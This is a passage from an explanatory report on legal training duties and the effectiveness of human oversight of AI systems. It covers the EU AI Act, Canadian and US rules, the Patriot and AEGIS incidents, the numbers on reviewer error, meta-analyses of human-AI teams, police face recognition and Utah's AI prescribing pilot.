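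The final text is closer to Parliament's position. It is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that organisations don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

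The duty is now about effort instead of results. Suppose a housing officer sends a tenant a deadline that a chatbot invented, because the officer didn't know that chatbots make things up. Under the original wording, the officer's ignorance was some evidence that the office hadn't ensured a sufficient level of AI literacy. The office now has a stronger defence if it offered a suitable course and the officer learned nothing from it, but it would still be in breach if it had done nothing.

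The new Article 4 still requires organisations to take account of the context of use, so a hospital that gave its nurses and its accountants the same course might struggle to defend that choice. But the article doesn't mention the errors of any particular system, so a general course with some hospital examples would probably be enough, even if it left out the sepsis alert.

National authorities enforce the duty in most cases. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaching Article 4, so the risk to a housing office depends on the country. The EU's AI Office directly supervises certain systems, including some whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For those systems, it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching any applicable part of the Act.

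### Which systems face stricter rules, and when

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as software that helps decide who receives a welfare benefit does. A system can also be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. A sepsis alert would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind. A chatbot that only drafts replies to tenants' complaints probably isn't high-risk, so Article 4 would be the only one of these training rules that applied to it.

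The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. Because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, lawmakers moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were available, with those dates as the latest possible, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

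A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start may never have to comply, because the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital that keeps an old sepsis alert could therefore remain exempt for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

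The high-risk training rules don't cover every product. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU safety laws, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same category. The Commission must add requirements like those of Articles 13 and 14 to the machinery rules by August 2028, but the instructions it was given don't mention Article 26, which covers trained overseers.

For medical devices, the Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26, so a hospital's duty to train overseers should still apply.

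### What the supplier must disclose

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include:

- the system's intended purpose
- its expected accuracy, the measures used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including through foreseeable misuse
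- its performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- information that helps deployers interpret the output, where applicable
- the human oversight measures, and the maintenance and updates the system needs

Much of the one-page sepsis lesson could come from the supplier's instructions. If the supplier knew that paracetamol made the alert less accurate, the instructions would have to mention it. But the test results in them would be the supplier's own, so the hospital would still need local validation to learn how often the alert missed sepsis in patients on its wards who had taken paracetamol.

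Neither Article 13 nor Article 26 expressly requires a hospital to validate a system on its own patients. Article 26 does require deployers to monitor the system in use. If they control the input data, they must also make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. A hospital could therefore meet its training duty by giving staff performance figures from very different patients, at least until monitoring revealed a problem.

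### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a high-risk system. The provider must design the system so that they can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate (the European Commission's *Article 14*):

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
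- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The first of these is specific to the system. The second requires a state of mind, which an inspector can hardly check. A supplier might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, but a warning alone didn't protect most of the Berlin students.

Article 14 puts this duty on the provider, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse looks after and how much time nurses have to check an alert. The Act partly addresses this by letting the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer in the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires the deployer to follow. A provider could, for example, require every overseer to complete 20 practice cases, and a hospital that ignored this would risk breaching the Act.

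Suppliers therefore have some power to set training standards for their customers. A demanding standard could put off buyers, but it could also help the supplier blame the hospital after an accident.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

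### Who must be trained

The explicit training duty is in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (the European Commission's *Article 26*). The 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged.

The Act doesn't define "necessary", and it sets no syllabus, number of hours or test. Read together with Article 14, the sentence implies that overseers must learn the limits of the particular system, but it doesn't state this explicitly. Deployers also remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

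The duty covers only the people assigned to oversight. A hospital might name one senior doctor as overseer and train that doctor thoroughly, while the nurses who act on the sepsis alert every day get only the general support that Article 4 requires. Nurses are usually the first to see an alert, so a hospital that wants the training to affect patients' care has to do more than Article 26 requires on this reading.

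Deployers may also lack evidence that their overseers are qualified. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether they have been trained. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system logs they control for at least six months. If the logs record what staff did after each output, they could show how often trained staff override the system, which would be better evidence than a chart.

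Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face a much smaller penalty than a private one.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and governs systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions. A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to its possible effects. In the 2023 version of the directive, which the government revised again in 2025, the required training depends on that level:

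- Level I: no specific training.
- Level II: documentation on the system's design and functions.
- Level III: the same documentation, and completed training courses.
- Level IV: the documentation, recurring courses, and a way to verify that employees have completed them.

The training covers the particular system, because employees must be able to review, explain and oversee how it works. Departments publish their impact assessments, so outsiders can see a system's level. But even at Level IV, a department has to verify only that employees finished the course, so it could comply without checking whether they had learned to spot the system's errors.

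In April 2025, the White House issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI and replaced a 2024 memorandum. Under it, agencies must train people who operate "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The training must be enough for operators to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks, and it should be periodic and specific to the product and its use.

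Agencies had a year to put this and the other minimum practices in place. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. Losing the system could be a stronger incentive than a fine, but each agency largely judges its own compliance.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to understand what the weapons' autonomous functions can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with them. The armed services must review training on these weapons periodically and certify that operators have received it. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The second review considers whether the training, controls and procedures let people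 exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

| | Who must be trained | About the particular system? | How compliance is checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who operate AI for the organisation | Context of use must be considered | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| AI Act, Article 26 | People assigned to oversee high-risk systems | Implied by Article 14 | Same authorities, from 2027 or 2028 |
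| Canada (2023 version) | Employees who review, explain or oversee the system | Yes | Published impact assessment; proof of completion at Level IV |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | Yes | Agency's own review; non-compliant use must stop without a waiver |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapon operators and commanders | Yes | Certification; senior review for many autonomous weapons |

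None of these rules sets a minimum score that operators must reach. The weapons directive comes closest to requiring proof that training works, but it covers the fewest systems. Errors in those systems can kill people within seconds.

### A flexible duty or a testable standard?

Supporters of a flexible duty argue first that it costs less. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its original change to Article 4 would save businesses €222.75 million, about half of the €429.5 million a year that the whole package of amendments could save. That estimate was for removing the duty on companies, so the final version, which keeps a weaker duty, will presumably save less. The Commission didn't carry out a separate impact assessment. Even if the estimate is right, whether the change was worthwhile also depends on how many errors the training would have prevented.

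A better argument against a single exam is that organisations use AI in very different ways. A florist who writes adverts with a chatbot doesn't need the same training as a nurse with a sepsis alert, and an exam for both would be too hard for the florist or too easy for the nurse. An exam could also become outdated with the next software update. A poor test can be worse than none if it makes people wrongly think they are prepared, as Tesla's European quiz might.

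Several groups opposed the Commission's change, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the EU's data protection authorities. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Telecoms companies supported the change, according to Niestadt.

The main weakness of a flexible duty is that an organisation can meet it with training that doesn't work. A company could give its staff the four-minute text from the Estonian trial, which didn't clearly help the pupils who read it, and record that everyone had read it. An inspector who saw only attendance records couldn't distinguish this from effective training.

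A testable standard can measure how well training works for a group without guaranteeing any individual's ability. A hospital could give each of 100 nurses four cases in which the alert had missed sepsis, using different cases for different nurses. If they handled 85% of the 400 cases correctly, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. That is precise enough to judge the training, although four cases are far too few to judge one nurse. The hospital would also need to include cases in which the alert was right, as in the practice exercise.

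This kind of test is expensive because it requires local cases with known outcomes. It makes little sense for the florist, and a flexible Article 4 is reasonable for low-risk uses like the florist's. The case for testing is much stronger for high-risk systems, where an error can make someone lose a benefit or die, and where the deployer should be collecting performance data anyway. The law could let each hospital choose its own course and pass mark, as long as the hospital recorded the results and could justify them to an inspector.

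Lawmakers might not need to amend the Act again to move in this direction. The Act already requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Article 26, and the Commission could use them to explain what evidence would show that an overseer has had the "necessary" training.

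## Can trained people oversee automated decisions effectively?

Training can teach overseers when to question a system's output, but they must also be able to act on what they know. A nurse may know that a sepsis alert often misses patients who have taken paracetamol. That knowledge won't help a patient if the nurse can't see the drug chart, has no time to examine anyone, or has to wait for a doctor who always follows the alert.

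### What an overseer needs besides knowledge

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- causal power: they can change the system's output or its effects
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it
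- self-control: they can pay attention, make a decision and carry it out
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk

In a workplace, causal power mostly means authority. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If a caseworker needs a manager's signature to override the software and the manager never signs, the override is a pseudo-option.

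Epistemic access requires evidence that doesn't come from the system. A caseworker who sees only the software's summary of a file can't tell that it leaves out a letter. Training can teach the caseworker to look for missing letters, but the office has to provide the file. Like the doctors in the sepsis lesson, caseworkers should form their own view before they see the output.

Overseers need enough time to use that evidence, but too little work can also be a problem. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so uneventful that their mind wanders and they lose the self-control that oversight requires.

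Finally, overseers need a reason to intervene, and their other duties can discourage it, as when a recruiter has to check a hiring system for unfairness but is judged on how quickly posts are filled. Accountability can help. In experiments described in Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors. Requiring people to follow procedures was less effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the work more satisfying, so that people want to do it well.

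These conditions also affect who deserves the blame for a mistake. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, a hospital that gives a nurse no time to check alerts can't fairly blame the nurse for missing an error.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a good result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An organisation therefore has to compare outcomes with and without the overseer.

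### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS air-defence systems both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, help classify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire without a human order unless an operator intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare them in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* because the Army and Navy trained their crews so differently.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a first-hand account of how the Army came to favour automatic operation of Patriot. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and it is easier to mistake one object for another, so the same control logic was much riskier.

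The Army at first advised crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. It changed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's use against Iraqi missiles made it confident in the system. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned in 1992 that this would lead to trouble.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. After that accident, commanders wanted a chance to check each target before firing, so they told units to keep their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the system fires once launchers are ready,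 and its interceptor hit the F-18.

The officer had the authority to stop the launch and did not want to fire, but had either forgotten or never known which mode the units were in. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand, but Hawley thought it unjustified because the crews had followed their training.

Afterwards, the Army added checks before firing, taught crews to question the system's classifications and included similar incidents in their training. But training didn't become much longer. Hawley reports that crews still made the same kind of mistake in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. This fits the experiments in which people learned to catch only the failures they had practised.

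The Navy emphasized human judgement more. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty.

Yet in 1988, the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS Vincennes, rejected the system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS also showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship in the region.

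The Army crews trusted a wrong classification, while the Navy crew acted against a correct one. A few accidents can't establish that each service's training caused its mistake. Patriot crews also had less time when facing ballistic missiles, which gave the Army a good reason to automate. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. The more limited lesson is that teaching people to rely on their own judgement doesn't ensure that they will read a screen correctly under extreme stress.

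### When review adds more errors than it removes

Most overseers review far less dramatic decisions, and the effect of their reviews can be calculated. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 12 of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 980 right ones.

| | System alone | After review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's errors that remain | 20 | 8 |
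| Right decisions overturned | 0 | 49 |
| Total wrong decisions | 20 | 57 |

The reviewer catches most of the errors and still almost triples the number of wrong decisions, because there are 49 times as many right decisions to spoil as wrong ones to fix. With the same catch rate, the review reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 12 of the 980 right decisions, or about 1.2%. In general, review helps if

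*o* < *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

where *o* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns, *c* is the share of wrong ones that they correct, and *e* is the system's error rate. For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors, the limits are as follows.

| System's error rate | Review helps if the reviewer overturns fewer than |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 15% of right decisions |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
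| 0.5% | 0.3% |

Telling the reviewer to override less often would mean fewer right decisions overturned, but also fewer errors corrected. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before they act. The reviewer in the example corrects 60% of wrong decisions and overturns 5% of right ones. In the theory's simplest model, if this reviewer becomes more cautious but no better at telling right from wrong, the review starts to help only when they overturn fewer than about 0.5% of right decisions, and by then they correct only about a quarter of the wrong ones. At best, they would correct about three errors and overturn one right decision, leaving 18 wrong decisions instead of 20. They would need better evidence or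 more skill to do much better.

The calculation so far weights all mistakes equally. If an uncorrected error did ten times as much harm as a needless override, the original reviewer would be worth having, because total harm would fall from 200 units (20 × 10) to 129 (8 × 10 + 49). The harms can differ this much for medical alerts, where a missed case may be fatal and an unnecessary examination takes ten minutes. They are less likely to do so for benefit claims, where wrongly stopping a payment can be as harmful as wrongly approving one.

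A reviewer can also do more good by checking fewer cases. Suppose local validation has found a failure mode that covers 100 of the 1,000 decisions and 15 of the 20 errors. If the reviewer checks only those 100 and performs as before, they correct 9 errors and overturn about 4 correct decisions. They check a tenth as many cases and leave 15 wrong decisions instead of 57. The five errors outside the group go unchecked, so the organisation needs another way to tell whether such errors are increasing.

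### How people and AI perform together

Experiments show that adding a person often makes a good system perform worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The results use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

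Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong's experiment on describing an AI's weaknesses.

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people improved on its results only on the bird task. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer. Someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling a system that usually classifies them correctly.

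The type of task mattered too. Combinations performed worse than the benchmark when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They did significantly better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but their gain over the benchmark on those tasks (*g* = 0.19) could be due to chance. Most oversight involves choosing between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a claim.

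Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. It is limited to generative AI and based almost entirely on different studies from the first. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

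Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular hospital.

The benchmark is also demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its system is better, and this may vary by type of case. Most of these experiments also tested how well people use advice from an AI that was wrong far more often than many systems in use, rather than whether someone can stop a rare disaster.

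Both analyses suggest that dividing the work may be better than having a person recheck all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it supports giving people the cases or subtasks where they have an advantage.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

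These results support the view that human review becomes a drawback once a system is good enough. As the error rate falls, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to change a correct decision to a wrong one. If each check takes three minutes, reviewing 1,000 decisions takes 50 hours, however few errors it prevents. In the Pakistani trial without deliberate errors, GPT-4o alone did better than trained doctors who could consult it.

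Organisations also often buy a system because it makes better decisions than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, says that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Green is a prominent critic of government algorithms, but accepts that a trustworthy one should make most or all of the decisions that need little human discretion. Too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

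This is a good argument against checking every decision by default, but it depends on the system being better than the reviewer where people use it. A supplier's average performance figure can't establish that, as hospitals found with Epic's first sepsis model. A reviewer who is worse on average may also have information that the system lacks, such as what a patient's daughter said that morning. And some decisions require a judgement about what is fair in an individual case, which accurate predictions don't settle.

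Oversight can continue without case-by-case review. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They also describe compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. A radiologist who compares hundreds of reports might notice that the software has become worse since a new scanner arrived, but one who corrects a single report may not.

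Systemic oversight still depends on people who know how to do the work. Stein warns that staff lose skills they don't use, and that in slow work, such as reviewing the safety of a nuclear plant, this can happen over months or years without anyone noticing. Stein recommends that reviewers periodically do the work by hand. An organisation that expects to save all 50 hours of checking should set aside some of that time for practice.

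### Do oversight rules protect people or systems?

In the same article, Green argues that legal requirements for human oversight can do harm even when the individual reviewer doesn't. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others say officials must be free to override an algorithm or that their oversight must be "meaningful". Green concludes that most evidence contradicts the assumption behind all of them, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

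A rule based on that assumption can give false reassurance. Officials may approve a system they would have rejected if it were to run without human oversight. When it goes wrong, they can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Suppliers and agencies can then take credit for a system's successes without answering for its failures.

Green gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and if it can change one, the judge's presence doesn't remove the concerns about its accuracy.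 Studies of similar scores found that judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

Medical evidence also supports the worry about false reassurance. Stein describes a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased AI made no significant difference. A hospital that bought a poor system and relied on its doctors to compensate could end up with worse diagnoses than before.

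Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that researchers have learned more about when oversight works. In some studies, operators caught a system's errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Better design can also help. In one method, the software returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose from every possible answer.

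These replies suggest that an agency could show that oversight works in a particular case, but they don't justify a law that merely assumes it will. Green's own proposal allows for this. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish its reasons and its evidence that staff can oversee the system, and then obtain public approval. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also says that adding a person doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to avoid accountability.

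Public approval under Green's approach could delay a useful system, and reviewers may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Agencies would also still need people with the power to correct individual mistakes. Someone whose benefits have stopped because of an error needs an official who can restart them that week, even if the agency tested the system thoroughly.

### Police face recognition

Police face recognition compares a photograph, such as one from a shop's security camera, with a database and returns people who look similar. The result is only a lead, and officers have to check whether it is right. In the best-known American example of this oversight failing, Detroit police relied on a false match to arrest Robert Williams for stealing watches in January 2020. It was the first known arrest in the United States based on a false face recognition match.

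Officers had good reason to distrust the leads. According to Green, Detroit's police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Police can also badly overestimate such systems. In a London trial of live face recognition, officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

After the arrest became public, the companies behind the Detroit system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to use the system, and that only a ban would prevent such harms. The detective did make a mistake, but punishing one person does little to protect future suspects if the rules stay the same.

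Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit officers must receive training on the risks of face recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour. They can't arrest someone on the basis of a match alone, or put a matched person in a photo line-up without independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the settlement for four years.

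The line-up rule deals with a problem that training alone might not solve. The software selects people because they resemble the person in the photograph. A witness who then picks out the match may only be confirming the resemblance, so the identification isn't independent evidence, as a phone record or a fingerprint could be. An officer who understands this can still feel pressure to close a case, so a firm rule doesn't leave the decision to the officer.

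The settlement binds only Detroit. In January 2025, the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face-recognition matches without other evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. The true number could be higher, because suspects don't always learn that police used the software. Nobody can calculate how often officers catch a false match without knowing how many searches police ran and how many leads they rejected.

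### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah tries to build up that kind of record before reducing human review. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI system from a company called Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

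| Patients | What a physician does |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) is the state's contract with the company, and the state's licensing division is also a party to it. The contract lasts 12 months from the launch. It exempts the company from certain rules and specifies that the exemption isn't an endorsement.

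An earlier Utah pilot lets another system renew existing prescriptions. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% of later ones would be sampled at random. Counting each class separately matters because a system that renews blood pressure tablets safely may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

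Both pilots start with close supervision and loosen it as evidence accumulates from the system's own patients. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, they move from real-time to systemic oversight. Acne is a sensible place to try this, since most mistakes with a skin treatment do less harm than a missed case of sepsis.

But the stages in Bruce's account depend on how many patients the system has treated, not how well it has treated them. For the count to work as a test, someone has to decide in advance how many errors would delay the next stage or bring back an earlier one. Even if physicians find no serious errors, the upper limit for the true error rate is 3% after 100 prescriptions, as with the housing office's 100 letters, and 0.6% after 500. These limits also assume that physicians notice every error, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a prescription they wouldn't have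 written themselves.

The system's error rate is much less certain for smaller groups. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the system might do worse with darker-skinned patients. If only ten of the first 100 patients had darker skin and the system made no mistakes with them, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 26%. The company could keep approving each prescription in advance for these patients until it had seen enough of them.

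A weekly sample can also be slow to reveal a new problem. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%, the first week's sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the rate rises to only 1%, the chance is 18%. The company could therefore go back to checking every prescription for a while after each update.
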